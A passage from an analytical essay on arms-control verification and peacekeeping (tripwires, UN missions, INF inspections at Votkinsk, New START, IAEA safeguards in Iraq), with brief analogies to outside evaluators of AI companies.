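| Probable failure, compared with near certainty of success | −15 |
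| Several thousand US casualties, compared with several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties, compared with several hundred | −17 |

The presence of troops increased support no more than a treaty did, even though troops were sent because treaties were weak. An attacker strong enough to make the odds even would reduce support by about twice as much as the troops increased it.

In those scenarios nobody had attacked the American troops, so the experiment left out the troop deaths that Schelling's argument depends on. Musgrave and Ward included such deaths in two later survey experiments. Their preprint, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), reports that attacks on troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and that the increase seemed to reflect a demand for revenge more than concern for the country's reputation. The published article, *The tripwire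 effect* (2023), concludes that the effect was "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

Other experiments give the theory more support. In one by Michael Tomz, cited by Reiter and Poast, participants read about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. Participants disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar reaction in Britain to the deaths of four combat pilots. Soldiers' deaths do seem to increase public disapproval of a leader who backs down, but that doesn't guarantee a war.

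A paragraph about an invented attack can't reproduce the effect of funerals and weeks of news coverage, and real presidents can stir up public anger or calm it. The experiments also measured what Americans would support, whereas deterrence depends on what a foreign leader expects them to support. If Russian or North Korean leaders believe in the tripwire, it may deter them even if American public support would be weak. The surveys weaken the usual explanation of how tripwires deter, but they don't measure whether tripwires make attacks less likely.

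### Deployments and disputes

*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, compared American deployments with disputes between states over several decades. It distinguished heavy ground forces from light ones, and troops inside the protected country from troops elsewhere in the region. Because the United States doesn't station soldiers at random, the study also modelled where it sent them.

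According to RAND's summary, the clearest evidence of deterrence was for heavy ground forces, particularly near a potential adversary but not on its border. The results were worse for light ground forces inside the ally's territory, which are the closest match to a tripwire. The National Interest's *A New Study Says If You Want to Prevent a War* quotes the finding that US forces stationed in the ally's territory, especially light ones, were associated with a higher likelihood of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

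Light forces may have done badly because small deployments provoke adversaries, or because the United States sends them to the allies most likely to face trouble. A model of where troops go can correct for the second possibility only as far as it captures what officials knew about the danger. The US Army sponsored the study and has an obvious interest in a finding that tanks deter, but it also fields light forces, so the results did not all favor it.

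Frederick and colleagues found less evidence of deterrence for more mobile forces. They suggest that mobile forces may show less commitment, or that their effects may be harder to measure. In *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition with Russia*, a later RAND study, Watts, Rooney and colleagues (2022) advised using short-notice deployments to supplement a lasting presence rather than replace it.

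### What reassures an ally

Troops are also supposed to reassure the country they protect, which may require something different from deterrence. In "Trivial Tripwires?" (2022), Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg treated reassurance as a product of resolve and capability. According to Mastro's summary in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, they compared tripwires, fighting forces, transient demonstrations and offshore presences. They relied largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe, and found that fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment, made countries feel safest.

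Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg had earlier interviewed former senior policymakers from the Baltic states. *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018) reports that these officials valued American "skin in the game" but also wanted weapons that could counter Russian airpower. It adds that a small force might fail to reassure allies if they expect Washington to pull it out in a crisis. Schelling thought the soldiers' vulnerability made the promise believable, but on this account it gives their government a reason to bring them home early. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg therefore recommended drones and ships with air defences, which a president could leave in place at less risk to American lives. They still regarded a permanent base as the ideal signal, but thought it would face serious political obstacles.

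Mastro objects that a force serves as a tripwire because of the danger it is in, not its size, and that its capability depends on which enemy it faces. She also doubts that results from Europe apply to Asia, where even temporary operations can be dangerous. Her point about danger matters for any comparison with inspectors, who are seldom in much danger. The results are also limited because the experts reported what made them feel safe, which may not be what would protect them.

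The public may prefer different measures from experts. *Credibility in crises* (Sukin and Lanoszka 2024) reports a survey experiment run in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents assessed military deployments, summits, economic sanctions and public statements of support. They favoured sanctions and statements, partly because these helped to manage the risk of escalation. Sukin and other colleagues later surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries. Peace Research Center Prague's *How did the U.S. reassure the public during the Russo-Ukrainian war* reports their argument that restraint may strengthen confidence more than displays of resolve. The experts gave their views before the invasion and the public during it, so timing may explain the difference as much as expertise does.

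Allies also have to consider whether the troops will stay. *What's in a Tripwire* (Work, 2022) found that US presidents' plans to cut or withdraw forces in South Korea were repeatedly delayed, which suggests that a long-established presence can be hard to remove. The withdrawal of 1949 shows that it can still happen. Troop levels are stable in most years but can change quickly, as Blankenship noted in Good Authority's *Biden's in Europe to reassure nervous allies* (2021). President Biden had just cancelled his predecessor's plan to withdraw 12,000 troops from Germany. An ally that relies on such troops therefore also depends on the outcome of the next US election.

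### Peacekeepers between former enemies

Peacekeepers usually arrive after a ceasefire, with the consent of the parties. Neither side expects the countries that sent them to enter the war if the truce collapses, so any effect they have must come mostly from what they do on the ground.

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied whether peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present, most fully in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008). Her main difficulty was that the United Nations chooses where to send them, which can make simple comparisons misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 fragile ceasefires and 50 sturdy ones. Without peacekeepers, war would return in 60% of the fragile cases and 20% of the sturdy ones, and peacekeepers halve both risks. If they go to 40 fragile cases and 10 sturdy ones, war returns in 13 of the 50 places with peacekeepers and 14 of the 50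 without. A researcher who compared only these totals would conclude that peacekeepers made almost no difference.

Fortna first examined where peacekeepers went and found that they tended to go where peace was harder to keep. She then compared ceasefires, controlling for conditions that might affect both the decision to send peacekeepers and the chance of renewed war. In this comparison, peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than half. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) instead matched cases with UN missions to similar cases without them. They also found that missions prolonged peace after a war, but did not find that missions shortened wars already under way.

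Neither method can correct for factors that researchers haven't measured. Warring parties that accept peacekeepers may be more serious about peace than the available data indicate, which would make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. Peacekeepers may also go to places that diplomats privately know to be especially dangerous, which would lead studies to underestimate the benefit.

In Fortna's results, small, lightly armed missions that relied on consent often did as well as larger ones with authority to use force. To find out why, she interviewed government and rebel leaders in Sierra Leone and Mozambique, which had peacekeepers, and in the Chittagong Hill Tracts of Bangladesh, which didn't. Much of the peacekeepers' contribution was political or economic. They could reassure each side that the other wasn't preparing an attack and settle incidents before they escalated, and foreign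 aid gave leaders a reason to keep the peace.

Unarmed monitors look much less effective in a study by Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013), which compared monthly numbers of UN personnel with monthly killings of civilians in African civil wars between 1991 and 2008. Killings fell as the UN sent more troops and more police, and the reduction was large for missions with several thousand troops and several hundred police. Larger numbers of military observers, who are unarmed, were associated with more killings.

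The UN may send observers where violence is getting worse but governments won't risk troops, so a correlation between observers and massacres doesn't show that observers cause them. A 2014 study of battlefield deaths by the same three researchers found that armed troops were associated with fewer deaths, but police and observers were not.

Fortna's results can be reconciled with those of Hultman and her colleagues because they studied different situations. Fortna studied places where fighting had stopped and both sides often had reasons to keep the peace, so a monitor who could dispel false alarms was valuable. Hultman and her colleagues studied wars in which armed groups were deliberately killing civilians. Troops can stand between such a group and a village, while an unarmed observer can only report what happened. Observers therefore seem to help parties that want to comply but fear each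 other, and to do little against a party that has decided to attack.

### Two missions that depended on consent

The UN Emergency Force, created after the Suez war of 1956, patrolled the Egyptian side of the border with Israel for over ten years. Israel refused to admit it on the other side. On 16 May 1967 Egypt asked the force to leave its border posts. U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, replied that he would treat a request for partial withdrawal as a request for full withdrawal. Two days later Egypt requested full withdrawal, and he agreed the same day. President Nasser soon closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and on 5 June Israel attacked.

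In 1967, the UN Emergency Force in Egypt had about 3,400 armed soldiers but no mandate to stay against Egypt's wishes. But Egypt couldn't remove them quietly. Their departure helped warn Israel that something had changed, and the crisis became a war within three weeks. UN Secretary-General U Thant may also have made matters worse by insisting that the force either stay in full or leave entirely, since Egypt's first request had been narrower. Critics accused him of giving in too fast, but he had little to bargain with, because some of the governments that had supplied the soldiers were ready to take them home and Israel still wouldn't let the force move to its territory.

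The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, ran the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine from March 2014 until March 2022. Its unarmed civilian monitors patrolled both sides of the front line in the east and used fixed cameras and drones. The cameras could watch at night, when patrols were rarely out, while the patrols could question residents and inspect damage up close. Combining people with sensors therefore made the monitoring harder to block, but both could still be obstructed. Armed men often turned patrols back at checkpoints, particularly in areas that the Ukrainian government did not control, and the drones met jamming and gunfire.

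In some years the mission recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations. It generally didn't say who was responsible, and it couldn't punish anyone. Fighting might have been worse without it, especially where monitors arranged local truces so that engineers could repair water and power lines, but there is no comparable front line without monitors to check this against. The OSCE worked by consensus, so Russia, a party to the conflict, could end the monitoring by vetoing the mission's renewal, without having to expel anyone. It did so a few weeks after its full-scale invasion.

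### Inspectors without weapons

The finding that large forces deter better than small ones depends on their ability to fight, so it gives no reason to think that 30 inspectors deter better than three. The results for UN troops and police don't apply to inspectors either, because inspectors can't physically stop a violation. The nearest equivalent for an inspector would be the authority to halt the activity, for example by sealing a machine or blocking a shipment.

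The tripwire effect transfers poorly to inspectors, since even soldiers' deaths moved American opinion only modestly in Musgrave and Ward's experiments. Any penalty for expelling an inspector will probably have to be set in advance, for example by a law that suspends a company's licence or a contract that lets its customers leave. Without such a penalty, governments may respond to an expulsion as they did in 1967, when they had plenty of warning but no agreed plan.

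The problem of the fait accompli can also arise without weapons. Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea when he expected to win before the Americans could respond. A company might likewise release a dangerous model before its evaluators could persuade anyone to act. In that case, a faster route from the evaluators to a regulator would help more than a larger evaluation team.

Fortna's evidence is the most encouraging for unarmed monitors, since small missions that relied on consent did well in her study. She studied pairs of enemies who each feared that the other would attack, and who gained directly when a third party calmed that fear. Two AI companies or governments that would both slow down if they trusted each other are in a similar position. A company that promises the public it will be careful is not, because the public has made no promise in return that the company needs someone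 to check.

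## Inspections both sides accepted: test bans, missile treaties and satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, spent more than sixty years negotiating over how to check each other's promises about nuclear weapons. Some of their agreements relied only on satellites and other distant sensors, while others allowed inspectors into missile plants and bases. Their first serious negotiations over inspectors led to a treaty that did not require on-site inspections.

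### Three inspections or seven

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1960s, underground tests caused the most difficulty. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air or under the sea, but the main evidence of an underground test was ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause.

Seismologists had some ways to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is a push towards some seismometers and a pull away from others. An earthquake also tends to send stronger slow waves along the surface than an explosion with the same initial jolt. These differences are clear in large tremors but are lost in background noise in small ones, and a state could weaken the signal further by setting off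 its bomb in a large cavity. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, reported the American view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The newspaper's own view was that recent advances in seismology made the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

Even a clear signal of an explosion didn't prove it was nuclear, since mines use large chemical charges. Inspectors could go to the spot, look for disturbed ground and drill for radioactive debris.

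The two sides haggled over the number of visits for years. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Washington suggested 20 a year in 1960 and Moscow countered with three. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev revived it in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Americans came down to ten and then to seven, but the Soviets wouldn't go above three.

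The difference mattered less the better seismometers could tell tests from earthquakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state hides four tests among 20 suspicious tremors in a year, and that inspectors choose at random which tremors to visit. Three visits would find at least one test 51% of the time, and seven visits 85% of the time. If better seismometers ruled out ten of the earthquakes, three visits would find at least one test 83% of the time. Better seismometers could therefore have replaced most of the disputed visits.

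But no seismologist could say what chance of detection was high enough. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government should accept. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many visits they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The preface to SIPRI's book warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. A gap of four visits a year looks small enough to close, so the failure to close it suggests that one or both governments had other doubts. They also still disagreed about how the inspections would work and about the treaty's wording.

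The Soviet Union had long argued that instruments outside its borders were enough to verify a test ban. Western governments feared that a treaty without strict controls would set a bad precedent, according to *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. This removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed within weeks.

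The treaty's negotiators solved the verification problem by banning only what they could check from a distance. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but weapons designers could keep testing underground, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

### Treaties that satellites could check

In 1972 Washington and Moscow took a similar approach to missiles. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and an interim agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspections. Each side watched the other with its national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A joint commission met to discuss doubtful cases.

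Satellites could verify limits on launchers because silos take months to dig and don't move, and missile submarines can be photographed in the shipyard. But satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. SALT I set no limit on warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to each missile.

The most famous violation of the ABM Treaty was of a kind that satellites can easily detect. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to direct a defence of the whole territory. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and in 1987 it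 let American congressmen walk through the unfinished building. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in October 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it.

Satellites detected this violation before the radar was working, early enough to deprive the Soviet Union of any gain. But the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until six years after its discovery. The photographs showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, but Soviet officials could still dispute its purpose. Visitors on the ground could judge the purpose better, though their visit didn't end the argument either. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted new treaties, and the United States had said it wouldn't sign one on long-range weapons while the radar stood. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) likewise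 concludes that whether the parties resolved disputes under the ABM, START and INF treaties often depended less on technique than on their commitment to arms control.

### A treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but included no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

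The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. They learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

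Satellites were little use because a fermenter for anthrax looks much like a fermenter for vaccines, and both sit indoors. Inspectors might not have stopped the programme either, because they would have faced a similar difficulty. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, their hosts denied any work on weapons and kept some areas closed. The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, but they already had a defector's account to guide them.

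The lack of inspections may also have been one reason Moscow signed. The United States could accept a treaty without them because it had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969 and saw little military use for such weapons. If the treaty had required serious inspections, the Soviet Union might not have signed in 1972, and it would then have had the same weapons without breaking any promise.

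### Living at the factory gate

SIPRI noted in 1985 that verification measures had slowly become more varied and thorough. The most impressive provisions were in the three treaties still under negotiation. In 1987, Gorbachev accepted inspections that went far beyond those Khrushchev had refused.

The INF Treaty of 1987 covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 with inspectors watching. Making sure that nobody built more was harder, because the Votkinsk plant still assembled the permitted SS-25, which closely resembled the banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the American inspection agency's official history, reports that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. Their second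 stages, inside the closed canisters, differed in length by 20 centimetres, at 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25.

The first 24 Americans gathered at Votkinsk in early July 1988. They patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and worked around the clock in shifts of four. *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (2019), a second copy of the history, explains that most of the permanent staff came from a private contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. It supplied up to 23 of the 30 residents, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. Military officers and treaty specialists led the team and dealt with Soviet officials.

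When a railcar large enough to hold a banned missile came out, the inspectors measured it. The treaty also let them scan it with an X-ray system, CargoScan, that could show the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile at random and look into its open canister. These checks couldn't replace the scanner, because if 40 missiles left in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have only a one-in-five chance of finding it.

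The Soviet inspectors had less to look for. The Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile, and the United States offered it for inspection mainly for reciprocity. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week. The Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II stage, and the Soviet inspectors checked the cargo with a tape and a measuring rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also had the right to install an X-ray system but chose not to.

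CargoScan caused the most serious dispute. It still wasn't operating a year after the inspectors arrived. Soviet engineers had yet to finish the buildings for it, the Americans had yet to deliver and test the equipment, and Soviet officials had yet to approve the technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures. The two governments signed an agreement on the equipment in December 1989, but two months later Soviet officials raised further objections about X-ray safety and the storage of the magnetic tapes.

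On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to leave the car in a building on the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it. On 9 March the Soviets said they would take it away unscanned. The commander had it photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

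US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner, which was in use by the end of March. The Federation of American Scientists gives the American side of the story, so it may not represent the Soviet objections fairly. But even by this account, the Soviets opened the canister during the dispute, which a government hiding an SS-20 inside would have been very unlikely to do.

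The hosts also kept the residents under close control. An American nurse who worked there in 1991 recalled 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead for permission to leave, often didn't get it, and always had an escort.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after the 13 years it provided for. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* dates American complaints about Russian violations back to at least 2013. They concerned a new cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. Russia refused to let Americans inspect the missile in December 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). The United States left the treaty in 2019.

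This doesn't show that inspectors had deterred Russia until 2001. The missile came from a different design bureau, in Yekaterinburg, so a team at the Votkinsk gate would have missed it. Examining the missile might not have settled the argument either, because its range depends on fuel and engine performance that an inspector can't measure from outside.

### Counting warheads

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons and kept the American inspectors at Votkinsk until 2009. It counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that a missile didn't carry more. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile. This total was more accurate but harder for outsiders to check by satellite.

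Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how inspectors checked warheads. The host declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads themselves. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year.

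The host didn't know which ten missiles the inspectors would choose, so even this small sample could expose cheating. Suppose a country has 500 missiles and secretly adds one warhead to 50 of them. Ten random checks would find at least one extra warhead about 65% of the time. If it adds warheads to only ten missiles, the chance falls to about 18%. The inspections were much better at exposing a large deception than a small one. They supplemented twice-yearly declarations and notices about missiles entering or leaving service. By February 2023 the two countries had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

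The inspections had stopped by then, because both governments had agreed to pause them in March 2020 over COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors. Moscow's explanation, in TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, was that Western sanctions over Ukraine had blocked its inspectors' flights and made visas and payments difficult, so only the Americans would have been able to inspect. Washington replied that Russia was misusing an exemption in the treaty and that inspectors could take commercial flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

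President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. His conditions for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms-control talks, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports. Neither condition concerned how the inspections worked. Washington then withheld its own data and, as the U.S. State Department (2023) announced, stopped admitting Russian inspectors. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits.

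### What each side could see afterwards

American officials then had to judge Russia's compliance without inspectors or Russian data. In their report on 2024, they expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But they said Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. They acknowledged that renewed inspections and data wouldn't have removed all the uncertainty, but said they would have been "uniquely valuable". According to NTI, officials could not confirm in three reports in a row that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

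The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) likewise said that each side could probably count the other's long-range missiles, launchers and heavy bombers from a distance with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about the warheads over time.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign ministry said that neither side had any further obligations, though Russian officials later said they would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. Such a promise is hard to rely on without a way to count warheads, because either country could add more to its existing missiles without building new silos. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned senators that Russia could outpace the United States in adding warheads if Washington began expanding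 first, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

*Four options for arms control after New START* (Woolf, 2026) argues that both countries lost insight and predictability as well as limits. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) proposes a new treaty centred on inspections and information-sharing instead of numerical limits. Governments usually agree on a limit first and then look for a way to check it. Putting inspections first would make sense if the greater danger were each side overestimating the other, but with no limit to check, inspectors could find only false declarations.

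Neither plan has come close to adoption. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement.

### Sensors or people

Remote monitoring has improved much since SALT. In 1972, the first Landsat, a civilian satellite, produced images at 80-metre resolution. In *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Göttsche and Glaser (2021) list commercial satellites that resolve about 30 centimetres, and say existing fleets can photograph the whole planet every day. Radar satellites can image the ground through most clouds. Göttsche and Glaser hope these tools will make verification more robust, less intrusive and possibly cheaper.

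The saving is plausible when a state already has the satellites. Furnishing and equipping the Votkinsk compound alone took ten military cargo flights in one month, and the inspectors who lived there needed housing and medical care for years. A satellite also reveals less about the host's other secrets than a person walking through a plant, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security. Most importantly, the host can't expel a satellite as it can an inspector. Russia ended the New START inspections by refusing them, but the United States continued to count Russian silos by satellite.

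Sensors still can't easily detect anything small that stays indoors. Sampling the air over a wide area could detect some secret nuclear work, but Göttsche and Glaser report that plants enriching uranium with gas centrifuges would be the hardest to find. A satellite that can tell a car from a van can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, because the cone hides them at any resolution.

| Agreement | On-site inspections | What monitors could check | What they could not |
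|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | None | Tests in the air, under water and in space | Small underground tests, which stayed legal |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | None | Silos, submarines, large radars | Warheads; the purpose of a radar |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Very little | Work inside laboratories |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Visits and resident inspectors until 2001 | Destruction of missiles; what left two plants | Production at plants that nobody visited |
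| New START, 2010 | Up to 18 visits a year, none after March 2020 | Launchers and, during visits, warheads on chosen missiles | Small excesses in warheads; warheads in storage |

Göttsche and Glaser discuss the Votkinsk arrangement in a chapter on monitoring *without* on-site access, because the inspectors treated the plant as a "black box" and checked only what came out. The inspectors mostly operated instruments, and sensors that send data home might now do some of that work. But inspectors could also open a canister and argue with the plant's managers, which no camera could do.

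### Rivals as inspectors

All the inspectors at Votkinsk, Magna and the New START bases worked for the other side, which gave each host a reason to treat them well. A team restricted at one plant could expect its government to impose a similar restriction at the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their own team in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Utah to see it for themselves.

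Because the inspections were reciprocal, the two systems also collapsed together. Russia closed its bases to inspectors partly because, it said, its own inspectors couldn't travel, and the United States then closed American bases. A dispute over Ukraine thus ended warhead counts in both countries. If a neutral agency had done the inspections, neither government could have retaliated by barring the other's inspectors, although a host could still have refused visas to the agency's inspectors.

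Each team also had its government's backing. The dispute over CargoScan went from a site commander to the US Secretary of State within days, and the Soviet Union risked losing other treaties if it refused to settle. An outside evaluator at an AI company usually has neither that backing nor a laboratory of her own that the company wants to inspect. The good results at Votkinsk are therefore weak evidence of what a third party could achieve with access alone.

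### Did access cause compliance?

The Soviet government dismissed inspectors as spies in 1961, but in 1988 it let Americans live beside a missile plant. Better equipment made the later arrangement easier to design, but the change in what Soviet leaders wanted mattered more. Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the missiles and was willing to let foreigners watch. His desire for the treaty explains the access and much of the compliance, so the success of the INF inspections doesn't show how much the inspectors deterred cheating.

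New START offers a rough test of whether inspectors held Russia back, because the treaty's limits stayed in place after they left. If their presence had been the main restraint, nearly six years without them should have produced a large build-up. American officials saw none through 2024, and CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports that their next assessment, in January 2026, was similar. But satellites could still have revealed some kinds of large build-up, and the United States could have responded by adding warheads of its own. Inspectors would have made the most difference to small violations, which American officials couldn't rule out.

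Compliance with agreements that had no inspectors was just as mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963 because they had agreed to and any test would have been obvious. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale when hardly anyone could have noticed. Compliance seems to have depended on whether a state wanted the weapon and whether others were likely to find out. None of these cases suggests that an on-site inspector deters more than a sensor with the same chance of detecting a violation.

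There is a better case that access made some agreements possible. The Soviet Union would not stop making the SS-25, and the United States would not accept a ban on the SS-20 that it could not check at Votkinsk. Stationing thirty inspectors and an X-ray machine there allowed both governments to sign. In 1963 they couldn't agree on inspectors, and underground testing continued.

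## Inspections under pressure: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Zaporizhzhia

Iraq, North Korea and Iran accepted inspectors from international bodies, mostly under pressure, and all three later shut inspectors out or reduced what they could see. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, IAEA staff work under an occupying army while a war goes on around them.

### How IAEA safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The system starts with bookkeeping. A plant reports its stocks and shipments, and inspectors work out what is missing:

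material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 512 kg has 8 kg unaccounted for. The missing uranium may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it.

An operator could falsify the books, so inspectors also visit to weigh containers, take samples and check that the plant matches its declared design. They seal containers and leave cameras running to cover the time between visits. A seal only shows the next inspector whether someone has opened the container, so it is of little use if no inspector comes back. The IAEA calls an unbroken record of where the material has been "continuity of knowledge". Once inspectors lose it, they have to count everything again, and they can count only what they can find. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)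 argues that no political announcement can replace accounting, design checks or access.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council said it would lift economic sanctions on Iraq only if the country gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice, take any document and interview anyone, but no coalition troops stayed in Iraq to back them up (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, 2018).

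Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, listed 53 Scud-type missiles and some chemical weapons, and denied any nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June, inspectors at a military base photographed trucks driving away with equipment for enriching uranium. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in the lecture *Cheaters Dilemma*, recounts that Iraq first insisted it had no nuclear weapons programme, then admitted to one within days. The size of the programme surprised the United States, which had just bombed Iraq for six weeks.

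Iraq worked hard to hide what inspectors hadn't yet found. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), draws on the memoirs of Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's work on uranium centrifuges. His team stripped their laboratory down to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium. In September 1991, Iraqi guards held inspectors in a car park for refusing to hand back documents about the bomb project.

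By January 1999 UNSCOM had destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and overseen the destruction of almost 700 tons of chemical agent, according to Koch and colleagues. It had also accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 Scuds.

The biological programme took longest to uncover. Inspectors had strong evidence of it by early 1995, and Saddam Hussein's advisers argued about what to admit. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit the programme existed. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, feared this would reopen every other file. They compromised, and in July Iraq said it had produced biological agents but never put them into weapons.

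Kamel defected to Jordan the next month. Iraqi officials assumed he would reveal everything, so they put boxes of previously hidden documents in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Iraq then admitted that it had filled warheads with biological agents. It also admitted to a crash plan, begun after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Hymans (2014) calls the agency's failure to discover this plan a big miss, although the plan had hardly progressed beyond the planning stage.

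Inspectors had forced the July admission before Kamel left, and his defection was useful partly because they were there to collect the documents and compare them with four years of earlier declarations. US Vice President Dick Cheney's later argument that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did therefore understates the inspectors' role.

### Why a disarmed state couldn't prove it

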